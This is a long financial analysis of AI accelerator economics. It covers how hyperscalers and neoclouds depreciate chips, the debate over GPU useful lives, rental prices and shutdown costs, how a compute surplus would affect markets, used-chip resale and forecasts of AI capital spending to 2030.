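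Cloud companies keep chips for a long time. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. These ages overstate how long individual machines ran, because the companies bought some of them well after launch. Software can end a chip's useful life before the hardware wears out. In August 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from CUDA, the software programmers use to run work on its chips.

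There is less evidence for the newest accelerators, which run hotter and sit in denser racks.

### What the companies' accounts assume

No company's annual report gives a separate useful life for accelerators. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, found only a combined category for servers and networking equipment. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* gives the dollar effects of Amazon's changes to its useful-life estimates, and Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* gives the date of Microsoft's last change.

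| Company | Life of servers now | Recent changes | Effect on yearly depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some | Five to six years in January 2024; some back to five in January 2025 | Down $3.2 billion in 2024; up $1.4 billion in 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most moved to 5.5 years in January 2025 | Down $2.9 billion in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Four to six years in January 2023 | – |
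| Microsoft | Two to six years | Four to six years in July 2022 | – |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Five to six years in January 2023 | Total expenses down $20 million in 2023 |

Amazon shortened the useful lives of some of its equipment on the same day that Meta lengthened most of its own. Amazon attributed the change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It also took about $920 million of charges on equipment it had decided to retire early.

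Amazon didn't say how much equipment it had cut from a six-year useful life to five, but an upper limit can be estimated from its filings. The change added about $510 million to depreciation in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about $2 billion. Depreciating a new machine over five years instead of six raises the yearly charge by a thirtieth of its price, so the affected equipment cost at most about $60 billion, roughly a third of Amazon's servers and networking equipment.

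*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that CoreWeave's lenders accepted a similar lifespan for its chips, agreeing to reduce their assumed value in equal steps to zero over six years.

### Michael Burry's charge

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, called extending the assumed useful lives of equipment "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He pointed out that the average life assigned to servers and chips had risen from 3.6 years in 2020 to about 5.7 (Altimetry), and he put the economic life of an AI chip at two to three years (Hashrate Index). He estimated that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, which he thought would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta (Fortune, 2025).

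The companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year:

Yearly charge = cost / useful life

Depreciation on $1 billion of servers is $167 million a year over six years or $333 million over three. If the machines last only three years, a company that assumes six understates its costs by $167 million in each of those years. It then still has $500 million on its books for machines it no longer uses, and must charge that later or write it off at once. The total cost is the same whichever lifespan the company assumes. But while purchases grow quickly, the understatement on new machines outweighs the correction on old ones, so reported profit stays too high.

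If Burry is right about three-year lives, his $176 billion estimate is now too low. If all four hyperscalers divide their capital spending as Alphabet does, they will spend about $475 billion on servers and networking in 2026. For those purchases alone, depreciation over three years would exceed depreciation over six by about $79 billion a year. Counting half a year in 2026, the difference would total nearly $200 billion by the end of 2028.

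Finviz's *Michael Burry Warns MSFT, GOOG, META Are Using 'Sinister' Accounting* reports that Burry later assumed a life of 2.5 years and estimated that the hyperscalers overstated earnings by 24% on average. It also reports that he argued a 2.5-year life would make their reported profits vanish. The two claims conflict, because correcting a 24% overstatement would cut reported profits by only about 19%.

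Investors took seriously the worry that servers might not stay useful for long. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* cites a warning in *The Economist* that server lives of one to two years could cut the market value of big technology companies by $2 trillion to $4 trillion.

### The replies

Cooper (2026) argues in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that different useful lives for similar chips are not evidence of manipulation. Under accounting rules, a machine's useful life depends on how long the company expects to use it, and companies use their machines differently. A company that plans to sell its machines after three years should also subtract the expected sale price before calculating depreciation, which narrows the gap in annual depreciation between short and long lives. A company that picks too long a life has to explain a loss later, as Amazon did.

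Other replies concern how companies use old chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) compares accelerators with ordinary servers. Amazon raised the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in 2020, after finding enough varied work to keep older machines bringing in revenue. Satya Nadella said in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, has given conflicting views of how long accelerators stay useful. When Blackwell arrived, he said of the H100's generation, "You couldn't give Hoppers away," according to *AI Capex Arms Race*. By August 2026 he was saying the A100 had an economic life of close to ten years, according to LongPort's *A belated slap in the face is still a slap*. Each remark suited Nvidia's commercial interests at the time. The first encouraged customers to upgrade, and the second came as Nvidia was presenting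 AI data centres to investors as long-term infrastructure.

### Testing both sides against rents

One investor's analysis of Ornn's data put 2026 rents 9% to 143% above a six-year straight-line depreciation schedule. This test compares the share of its original rent that a chip still earns with the share of its cost still on the books. The result depends heavily on which rents are used. The H100 rows below use SemiAnalysis's series and start from the second half of 2023. The A100 row compares the $4.10 an hour that AWS charged in 2020 with Zeoli's range of $1.02 to $1.58 for September 2026.

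| Chip and price | Age | Share of original rent | Share of cost on six-year books |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | 2 years | 57% | 67% |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | 2.5 years | 79% | 58% |
| H100, composite index, March 2026 | 2.5 years | 42% | 58% |
| A100, September 2026 | 6 years | 25–39% | 0% |

Burry's criticism looked reasonable when he made it, because H100 rents had fallen faster than the chips' book value. SemiAnalysis recalls that analysts were criticising any cloud company that assumed a six-year life for its accelerators. By March, contract rents had risen back above the depreciation schedule, though the composite index had not.

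Rent that falls more slowly than the depreciation schedule is also weaker evidence than it seems that a chip has kept its book value. That value depends on all the rent the chip has yet to earn, not just today's rent. Suppose rent falls in a straight line to zero over six years, exactly matching the schedule. Halfway through, the chip has earned 75% of its lifetime rent, but the books still show half its cost. The accounts would therefore overstate profits in the early years.

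A better test adds up the cash. Zeoli takes an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network. Customers rent it 70% of the time, and each rented hour costs the owner 40 cents to provide. At spot rents it would have earned $32,500 in its first year and repaid its cost in about 17 months. But most owners rented on contracts, which paid much less in 2023. With contracts renewed every October at SemiAnalysis's prices, and $2.35 an hour in the last three years, the cash looks like this:

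| Year | Rent per hour | Cash earned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.98 | $15,800 |
| 2 | $2.00 | $9,800 |
| 3 | $1.70 | $8,000 |
| 4 to 6 | $2.35 | $12,000 a year |

On these numbers the owner is still about $6,400 short after three years, but earns roughly 19% a year if the chip lasts six. If rents had instead kept falling by a fifth a year from $1.70, the owner would have earned only about 6% a year over the six years. Most of the return therefore depends on the recovery in rents in 2026, and owners can't count on that happening again.

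The evidence is strong enough to reject a useful life of 2.5 years as a general rule. On that schedule, H100s bought in late 2023 would have been worthless by the spring of 2026, but customers were then paying more to rent them. CoreWeave has since signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. The same evidence gives much weaker support for expecting Blackwell chips bought at 2026 prices to earn enough for six years, because rents could fall well before then.

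### Why reported profits may still be too high

Even if accelerators do last six years, straight-line depreciation can overstate early profits when most of the rent comes early. In Zeoli's spot example, half of the six-year cash arrives in the first two years, but only a third of the cost is depreciated in that time.

The difference evens out over time for a single chip, but for a fleet it depends on growth, because a growing fleet has a larger share of young chips. Zeoli calculates that straight-line depreciation equals 31% of a fleet's cash earnings when the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% when it stops growing. A slowdown in spending would therefore lower reported margins by up to nine percentage points, even if no chips failed and rents didn't fall unexpectedly.

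Cooper sees another problem in American accounting rules, which don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately. Suppose $60 of a $100 system lasts four years and the other $40 lasts nine. Depreciating the whole system over its average life, weighted by cost, of six years gives a charge of $16.70 a year, whereas depreciating the parts separately would give $19.40 a year for the first four years.

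Companies also apply a new estimate of a machine's useful life only to future years. If a company planned on six years and decided after three that its machines would last only four, it would have to record half their cost as depreciation in the fourth year, three times the previous annual amount. Falling rents could prompt such a change, so depreciation might jump as revenue weakened.

Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still have made a bad investment. Meta is especially hard to judge because it uses its chips in its own business, and outsiders can't see how much each one adds to advertising sales.

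### What three-year servers would have to earn

If servers last three years instead of six, the annual charge on the hyperscalers' $730 billion of purchases in 2026 rises from about $139 billion to about $221 billion. To earn a 50% margin, the purchases would have to bring in $442 billion of revenue a year instead of $278 billion.

If accelerators are worth running for only three years, the revenue growth that Google Cloud and Azure need over the next year rises from 55% to about 88%. Their revenue grew 70% over the past year, so even that pace would be too slow. This is the most serious consequence of Burry's argument, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone has broken accounting rules.

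### The rent at which an owner switches off

The shutdown price, the rent below which a machine costs more to run than it earns, depends only on costs that would stop if the owner switched it off. Idle hours cost money too, so

Shutdown price = avoidable cost per hour / share of hours rented

An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.3 kilowatts, which costs about 10 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Zeoli puts space in a rented data centre at 36 cents an hour. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* prices an eight-chip H100 system at $240,000, or $30,000 a chip. At that price, replacing the 0.82% of chips that fail each year costs 3 cents an hour per chip. Published staff costs are scarce, but one technician costing $150,000 a year and looking after 1,000 chips would add about 2 cents.

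| Avoidable cost | Cents per hour |
|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling | 10 |
| Repairs | 3 |
| Staff (assumed) | 2 |
| Space | 36 |
| Total | 51 |

If customers rent the chip 70% of the time, the shutdown price is 73 cents. An owner with a long lease can't avoid the cost of space by switching the chip off, so that owner's shutdown price is about 21 cents.

To earn a 10% return on a $40,000 H100 over six years, the owner needs about $2.23 per rented hour. Rents could fall 67% from there before it made sense to switch the machine off, or about 90% if the owner had to pay for the space anyway. Even at the bottom of the market in October 2025, the cheapest one-year H100 contracts paid $1.45, twice the higher shutdown price. The six-year-old A100 is also still well above it. (The 51 cents is a fuller cost than Zeoli's 40, and the owner pays it in idle hours too. On this basis the 19% return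 calculated above falls to about 12%.)

Hardware can become unprofitable much sooner when electricity is the main cost, as it is in Bitcoin mining. DSHR's Blog (2025) cites an estimate that mining machines were worth running for only 16 months, although their owners depreciated them over five years. Miners compete for a fixed supply of new coins, so as others install more efficient machines, an older one earns less and soon brings in less than its electricity costs. Electricity accounts for only about 4% of the current rent of an H100, so competition from more efficient chips would have to push rents down much further before running the older chip lost money.

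A machine that comes off a long contract will therefore usually find another customer at some price. Cape Fear Advisors describe a range for the new rent. The owner won't accept less than it would save by switching the machine off, and the customer won't pay more than it would spend to produce the same computing itself.

### When a new chip can push out a working one

The shutdown price assumes that the owner has nothing better to do with the electricity. If a site can't get more power, an old chip takes up capacity that a new one could use. SiliconANGLE's *Reframing Jensen's Law* (2025) argues that chips which do more work per watt then raise revenue faster than costs, provided that demand is elastic. The owner should compare

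Earnings per kilowatt = (rent − running cost − purchase charge) / kilowatts drawn

The old chip has no purchase charge because its owner has already paid for it. The example below compares an installed H100 with a new B200, using the H100 rent from late November and the lower of the two B200 rents from early December. CloudRift prices an eight-chip B200 system at $375,000, which the example spreads over six years at a 10% return. The example also assumes that a B200 draws as much power as a GB300, about 2.1 kilowatts, and that customers rent both chips all the time.

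| Per hour | Installed H100 | New B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $2.95 | $6.62 |
| Electricity, repairs and staff | $0.15 | $0.23 |
| Purchase charge | – | $1.23 |
| Left over | $2.80 | $5.16 |
| Left over per kilowatt | $2.15 | $2.48 |

The B200 earns more per kilowatt than the H100 even after subtracting its purchase cost, so an owner with no spare power would make more money by replacing the H100. Keeping the H100 would be worthwhile only if it rented for at least about $3.37 an hour, more than four times the 73-cent shutdown price. When power is scarce, a chip can therefore be worth replacing even while it rents for far more than its shutdown price.

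The result depends on rents and on how long the new chip lasts. At $4.40 an hour, roughly what Nvidia pays IREN under its five-year contract, a new B200 would earn only $1.41 per kilowatt, and the owner should keep the H100. If the owner expected to replace the B200 after three years, its purchase charge would rise to $2.15, and keeping the H100 would again be slightly better. Rapid obsolescence therefore gives owners a reason to keep old chips, because each new one has less time to pay for itself.

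Owners probably need a larger gap than the table shows before they replace their chips. Rajgopal notes that new chips may need different buildings, power equipment and cooling, and the site earns nothing while technicians make the change. Existing contracts can also prevent replacement. The removed H100 may still be useful somewhere with spare electricity, if a buyer will pay to move it.

In a slowdown, a shortage of power might give owners little reason to retire old machines. If hyperscalers cut their chip orders while data centres already under construction kept opening, electricity would become easier to find. An owner could then keep an H100 running, in competition with newer machines, until its rent fell to 73 cents or less.

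## How a surplus would reach the market, and what it would do to prices

Chip orders could fall because customers want less computing, because lenders won't finance more machines, or because buyers lack data centre space with power to run them. Only weak demand would directly lower the price of renting accelerators. Tight credit and data centre delays would both limit the supply of new machines, so computing could stay scarce even while Nvidia's sales fell.

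| | Weak demand | Tight credit | Late power or buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | Fall | Fall, mostly at neoclouds | Hold up at first, then slip |
| Rents | Fall | Hold steady or rise | Hold steady or rise |
| Where the chips end up | In data centres, idle or rented cheaply | In the same data centres, under richer owners | In warehouses |
| Who gains | Customers | Buyers with cash | Owners of machines already running |

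### When lenders pull back

A neocloud that can't borrow stops ordering chips, but its existing machines keep running. If the company fails, those machines will probably pass to a richer owner.

Elon Musk predicted in October that more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death and consolidation" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*). The research firm Gartner forecast that 80% of neoclouds would stop operating by 2030. CoreWeave replied that lenders distinguish speculative capacity from companies with signed contracts and creditworthy customers.

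Bond prices that month gave some support to both views. Burns (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* that two of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds fell to between 77 and 80 cents on the dollar, while its loans secured on chips and contracts traded at about 98 to 99 cents. Investors had far more doubt about the company than about its individual deals. They were also wary of smaller firms. Shares in Elice, a South Korean neocloud, fell 32% on their first day of trading, and the Australian neocloud Firmus shelved its listing after three days.

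Feeley argues that many neoclouds will fail when they have to refinance, because their chips lose value faster than the companies repay their loans. His example is a $1 billion cluster with a $700 million loan. After two years, the cluster would be worth about $430 million if its resale value fell 57%, as H100 spot rents did between 2023 and October 2025.

The example leaves out repayments. A five-year loan at 9.5% with equal yearly payments would be down to about $457 million by then, so the shortfall would be $27 million rather than $270 million. Feeley's argument applies best to debt that the borrower repays only at the end, such as CoreWeave's bonds. He also wrote that a sustained recovery in H100 rents would change his mind, and that he saw none, but one-year H100 contracts had risen 38% in the five months to March.

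His precedent for what happens next is Global Crossing, a fibre company that went bankrupt in 2002. In December 2003 a Singaporean state-linked company paid $250 million for 61.5% of it, after a restructuring had cut about $11 billion of debt and preferred stock to $200 million. The cables kept carrying traffic after the sale, which valued the whole business, including its remaining debt, at about $600 million, or 4% of what the network had cost to build.

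Selling a cluster cheaply wouldn't by itself lower rents. The new owner would have the same electricity bill and potential customers as the old one, so it would charge the market rent and shut down at the same price. But it could survive low rents that would have bankrupted the company that built the cluster. Neoclouds would also have ordered less, so fewer new machines would arrive a year later, and rents would probably rise.

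### When chips arrive before the power

When a data centre is finished late, the company is left with chips it can't use, but it may be able to sell them to someone who can. MPAK (2026) reports in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* that B200s were selling in September for more than at their launch a year earlier. An owner who had bought chips at launch and never installed them could have resold them at a profit.

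That works only while other buyers have spare power. The median US power project completed in 2025 took 61 months from applying for a grid connection to starting commercial operation, according to Berkeley Lab figures that Feeley cites. No accelerator is worth storing for that long. If delays became widespread, stored chips would lose value while working ones became more expensive to rent. Feeley expects something like this in 2027, with a surplus of chips and a continuing shortage of power.

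### How weak demand would spread

If customers wanted less computing than owners had planned for, the effects would appear in roughly the order below, though several steps would overlap. The timings are estimates based on contract lengths, debt schedules and earlier gluts.

| Step | Time after demand weakens | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Spot rents fall | Days or weeks | Neoclouds with machines not on contract |
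| Delivery times shorten and buyers trim orders | One to three months | Server builders holding stock |
| Labs and hyperscalers sublet spare machines | Three to six months | Neoclouds seeking the same customers |
| Nvidia offers discounts or delays new models | Three to nine months | Nvidia, then its suppliers |
| Old contracts expire and owners re-let at lower rents | One to five years | Owners who borrowed against higher rents |
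| Weak borrowers default | Six months to two years | Shareholders, then unsecured lenders |
| Lenders seize and resell machines | A few months to two years more | Secured lenders |

Orders for accelerators would fall by more than their use, because faster deliveries would let buyers wait longer before ordering. No such fall has happened yet. NVIDIA reported that its data-centre revenue in the October quarter was 110% higher than a year earlier.

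A hyperscaler with too much capacity would first give up the machines it rents, because it has already paid for its own. Contracts limit how quickly it can do that, but a late delivery may let it leave early, as Microsoft did with the delayed project in Essex. Customers would have more reason to enforce deadlines in a slump than during a shortage, when they may overlook a missed one. Hyperscalers might then rent out their own spare machines at prices that a neocloud with heavy interest payments couldn't match.

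**Discounts and delays.** Nvidia could cut prices, give buyers longer to pay, or delay a new generation of chips while customers absorbed the old one. In 2022 it shipped fewer gaming cards than shops were selling and helped fund price cuts. Delaying a data-centre generation would be riskier now, since Google and AMD could use the time to catch up. A price cut would lower the value of the machines Nvidia had already sold, including those that secure its customers' loans. That would hurt Nvidia, which has put more than $170 billion at risk to support neoclouds, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*.

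Falling rents can cause a default only when a contract ends or a large debt falls due. CoreWeave must repay $11.0 billion of principal in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that 43% to 62% of this, or $4.7 to $6.8 billion, lies outside the loans tied to particular deals, so the parent company must find the money. The parent's creditors are paid from each deal's cash only after that deal's own lenders. Customers who have paid in advance could also lose money.

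**Repossession.** A lender that seizes a cluster may struggle to price it. McNulty compares chips with aircraft, which have certified appraisers, a global registry, standard maintenance records and a resale market that dates from the 1970s. Accelerators have a few rental indexes, the oldest of which began in 2024. Bankruptcy also takes time. Global Crossing's buyer completed its purchase almost two years after the company failed. Rents would fall no further if a court kept the machines running during that period, and the surplus would ease briefly if it left them idle.

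### How far rents would fall

If demand has the same elasticity at every price, the new rent is

P1/P0 = (Q1/Q0)^(−1/ε)

P0 is today's rent, and Q0 is the number of machines customers would want at that rent. Q1 is the number available, P1 is the rent at which customers take them all, and ε is the elasticity.

A 20% surplus could appear even while demand is growing, because Q0 includes growth in demand. If the hyperscalers kept their spending flat in 2027, their stock of machines would grow by about 38%. If demand at today's rents grew by only 15%, there would be 1.38 / 1.15 = 1.2 times as many machines as customers wanted at those rents.

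| Surplus | Fall in rents if ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 20% | 9% | 17% | 31% |
| 50% | 18% | 33% | 56% |

The elasticity here is for renting machines, and it is probably lower than the elasticity for AI work. If computing makes up 60% of the price of an AI service, a 10% cut in rents lowers that price by only about 6%. An elasticity of 0.7 for AI work then becomes about 0.42 for machines, and a 20% surplus would cut rents by 35%. But a research lab with a fixed budget for experiments has an elasticity of one, because it spends the whole budget whatever the rent. A 20% surplus would therefore probably lower rents by between 17% and 35% in the first year or so, and by less once customers had built new products around cheaper computing.

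Many owners would still earn a good return if rents fell by a third, because rents now include a large shortage premium. On the costs used earlier, with space charged in proportion to power, a new B200 must rent for about $2.04 an hour to return 10% over six years if it is always rented, or $2.91 if it is rented 70% of the time. The lower of the two published B200 rents in early December was $6.62, which could fall 56% before a chip rented 70% of the time returned less than 10%. This estimate leaves out the cost of sales staff and the network that connects the servers. A moderate surplus might therefore not stop companies ordering more chips.

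Rents for older machines would fall along with rents for newer ones. A B200 does a little over twice as much arithmetic as an H100, so a customer who could use either should pay no more than about 44% as much for the H100. If competition pushed the B200's rent down to $2.91 an hour, the H100 would rent for around $1.28. That would hurt anyone who bought an H100 at the 2023 price, but it is still well above the 73 cents at which an owner would switch it off.

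### Why contracts delay the fall and spot rents overshoot

Most machines are on contract, so the whole surplus is offered in the small part of the market that isn't. The formula treats all machines as if they were up for rent on the same day.

Suppose customers rent 100 machines, 80 on contract and 20 at spot prices, and owners then add 20 more without any growth in demand. The contract customers keep paying the old rent for their 80. The spot market has to absorb 40 machines instead of 20, so with an elasticity of one, the spot rent halves. As contracts expire, those customers join the open market too, and the rent there recovers:

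| Machines still on old contracts | Machines on the open market | Open-market rent compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 50% lower |
| 40 | 80 | 25% lower |
| None | 120 | 17% lower |

The initial 50% fall would greatly overstate the lasting drop in the price of computing. An owner whose machines were all on contract would see no change until renewal, when its prices would fall by 17% to 25%.

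Spot rents overshoot upwards in a shortage for the same reason. 华尔街见闻 reports that large buyers had taken nearly all of 2026's new chips on long contracts. Part of any fall from November's spot prices would therefore only reverse that overshoot.

Some contracts protect the owner for much less time than their length suggests. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, but after early 2027 it can leave on 90 days' notice, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). From then on, SpaceX will in effect have a three-month contract with a customer that supplied nearly a third of its third-quarter revenue. If market rents fell 30%, Anthropic could threaten to leave unless SpaceX cut its bill by about $11 billion a year.

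Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the agreement would not run past the middle of 2027, but Musk said Anthropic had told him it would very probably rent more. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic may give up are a small part of the total. At the $5 an hour SpaceX is asking for each, they would bring in at most $2.2 billion a year, about 6% of what Anthropic is due to pay.

### The market for used accelerators

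Few owners have a reason to sell working chips while rents are high, so the used market is still small and its prices are unreliable. Quotes for the A100 differ more than threefold:

| Source | Price | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Mobile Company, a reseller, April 2026 | $2,800–$4,500 a chip | $2,800–$4,500 |
| eBay listing of 9,600 chips in 300 racks | $60 million | $6,250 |
| Stoa, an online marketplace | $9,490 a chip | $9,490 |
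| Chinese black market, June 2026 | Up to $82,000 a server | Up to $10,250, if the server holds eight |

Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) describes a flood of chips from hyperscalers that are retiring clusters barely two years old. That fits poorly with CoreWeave renewing A100 contracts for three years, and Standard Mobile buys used hardware, so it benefits if sellers expect low prices. The eBay figure, from Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*, is only an asking price, and it covers 4,200 ordinary processors as well. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* lists reasons why quotes vary, including condition, region, quantity and how urgently the seller needs cash. A100 quotes can also vary because the chip came in two memory sizes and memory is expensive this year.

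Buyers seem interested in used accelerators. Compute Exchange, a marketplace for rented capacity, began handling used H100s and A100s in July. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports requests from start-ups, cloud providers and other businesses, ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. Those requests may not lead to sales, and Compute Exchange has not published the prices that buyers paid.

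Resale prices would fall faster than rents in a surplus, because running costs stay the same. An H100 rented out 70% of the time at $2.95 an hour earns an average of about $1.56 an hour over the year, after running costs of 51 cents an hour. If the rent fell 31%, it would earn about 92 cents, or 41% less. A buyer who expected the lower rent to last should pay 41% less for the chip. Feeley's example, in which resale values fall only as fast as rents, may therefore understate the risk to lenders.

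The maker's warranty may cover only the original buyer, or the maker may want to inspect the machine before covering a second owner. At the H100 failure rate recorded at Delta, the American research cluster, replacing broken chips would cost about $250 a year for each chip owned, so losing the warranty should matter little on average. The greater worry is that owners keep their reliable machines and sell the troublesome ones. McNulty notes that a faulty accelerator can produce wrong answers without crashing, a problem that a quick test before purchase could easily miss.

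The highest bidders are in China, but US export controls bar American sellers from sending most of these chips there. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found B300 servers priced at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price after the crackdown. If Washington relaxed the rules during a glut, Chinese buyers could buy much of the surplus.

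Tighter rules have the opposite effect. Parekh links the capacity now returning to the American market to new curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. That capacity totals 300 megawatts, enough to power about 144,000 GB300s.

An eight-chip H100 server is fairly easy to resell. It draws about 10 kilowatts including cooling, many existing data centres can cool it with air, and its accelerators cost about $207,000 at the chip price Stoa displays. Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 systems put 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack that works as a single machine. The rack needs about 150 kilowatts, or 2.1 kilowatts a chip, as well as coolant pipes and a floor that can bear its weight. Its chips cost about $4.9 million at Stoa's GB200 price. A small company could buy one used H100 server to try out, but it couldn't easily buy or use just eight chips from a rack. These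 racks will probably stay in their original buildings and be sold with the whole data centre.

Google's TPUs have even fewer possible buyers. They run on Google's software and connect through Google's network design, while most AI programmers have built their tools around Nvidia's CUDA. Google kept nearly all of its TPUs in its own data centres until recently, so outside engineers have little experience maintaining them. In a surplus, Google would be more likely to use spare TPUs itself or rent them out cheaply than to sell them, which would still push down rents for Nvidia's chips.

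### Who would gain, and what would stay scarce

Companies that rent by the hour and have no long contracts would benefit first. SemiAnalysis expects the return of shorter contracts to help new AI labs in particular, because large buyers had shut these labs out of the best capacity.

A university group with a $1 million grant could rent about 39 H100s for a year at $2.95 an hour, or 56 if rents fell 31%. Public programmes that give researchers free computing could also buy more for the same money. But governments often take a year or more to approve a large purchase, so they might miss the lowest prices. They could move faster by renting, or by keeping a budget ready for distressed sales.

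Labs with cash would gain from a surplus only to the extent that they hadn't already committed that cash. Anthropic would keep paying 2026 rents wherever its $900.9 billion of commitments fix the price and allow no early exit, while newer competitors paid less. OpenAI would have the same problem. A surplus would therefore help smaller labs catch up, if investors were still willing to fund them.

Large clusters with fast links between chips would be the last to become plentiful. Suppose a lab wanted to replace a 100-megawatt cluster of 48,000 GB300s with old H100s. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100 at the precision labs commonly use for training, so the lab would need about 120,000 H100s and 156 megawatts. The extra electricity would cost about $39 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a small sum for a lab of that size, but finding a site with another 56 megawatts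 could take years.

The lab would also have to gather 15,000 servers in one place, connect them with a fast network and keep them running. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, faults in the accelerators and their memory alone would interrupt training on 120,000 H100s about 30 times a day, compared with 12 times for 48,000 chips with the same failure rate. Each H100 also has much less memory than a GB300, so the lab would have to split a large model across more chips, which would then spend more of their time exchanging data.

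A surplus of old chips could still free some capacity on new clusters, even if labs couldn't train their best models on the old ones. Gavin Baker, the investor who reported a shortage of large clusters, says AI-assisted research could increase the number of experiments that labs run, according to EconoTimes. Many of those experiments are small, so a lab could move them to cheap H100s and keep its GB300s for the largest training runs.

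### Cheaper memory, then perhaps another shortage

Phone and computer makers would benefit from a fall in accelerator orders, because they compete with AI companies for memory. Micron, one of the three large memory makers, has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity to make as the same amount of ordinary memory. If AI companies cancelled some of their orders, manufacturers could in time use the freed capacity to make roughly three times as much ordinary memory as the high-bandwidth memory it replaced. Gamers would also notice, because the memory shortage has raised the value of old graphics cards, according to *Your old GPU could be worth more than you think* (Peachey, 2026).

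Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments would keep some orders coming, which would delay part of the fall for memory makers. Once those commitments ran down, suppliers would cut back on new factories and equipment, as they have after earlier gluts.

Those cuts could cause the next shortage, because a new chip or memory factory takes two years or more to build. Suppose owners have 20% more machines than customers want at the original rent, demand grows by 20% a year, and suppliers deliver only enough to replace retired machines. The surplus is gone after one year. After two, customers want 20% more machines at the original rent than exist, and with an elasticity of 0.5 the rent is 44% above its original level, or about twice its low point. If a supplier waited for rents to recover before starting a factory, it would open at the end of the third year at the earliest.

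## Forecasts for 2027 to 2030, and the signs that would show a downturn

Most forecasters expect spending on AI data centres to grow by 25% to 60% in 2027. Their growth forecasts for 2028 vary more, from 6% to 50%.

### What each forecast counts

In October 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast that nine companies would spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). The nine are the four hyperscalers, Oracle, and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In August, TrendForce had forecast about $1.3 trillion for 2027 (Evertiq, *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026).

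TrendForce gave three reasons for expecting faster growth in 2027: more expensive servers, component shortages, and suppliers wanting payment in advance. None of these means more machines, but TrendForce also expects AI server shipments to rise by 36% in 2027 and revenue from them by 92%, which implies a 41% rise in the average price. Inflation probably explains only part of that rise, because buyers are also moving from single servers to whole racks, which do far more work.

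Goldman Sachs has published several forecasts that cover different things. In June its base case for hyperscaler capital spending was $1.1 trillion in 2027, assuming extra AI investment would reach 2% to 3% of GDP, as investment in railways and cars once did. Its upper case of $1.4 trillion was an estimate of the most the companies could fund from their own cash and the investment-grade bond market (龙, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*, 2026). By September the bank expected $1.2 trillion from five American hyperscalers (东方财富网, *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元*, 2026).

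In December Goldman forecast that worldwide AI infrastructure spending would be $861 billion in 2026, $1.34 trillion in 2027 and $2.01 trillion in 2028 (东方财富网, *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元*, 2026). In August the bank's own economists had put worldwide AI investment in 2026 at $1.02 trillion, 18% above the December figure. *8000亿资本开支不是顶？* (卜, 2026) explains that they started from the hyperscalers' spending, added private companies and firms outside the United States, and subtracted what companies were already spending in 2022.

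In July, UBS expected hyperscalers to spend $673 billion in 2026 (Masoni 2026, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). If UBS meant the usual four companies, its forecast is well below what they plan to spend.

Two later forecasts are more pessimistic about the end of the decade. In November SemiAnalysis, which counts only accelerators, cut its spending estimate for 2028 by 28% and its estimate for 2030 by 40%, to $923 billion (EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026)). In December Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neocloud spending for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). It also lowered its spending forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and Amazon by 2%. The neocloud cut averages about $129 billion a year, less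 than a fifth of what the four hyperscalers are spending in 2026.

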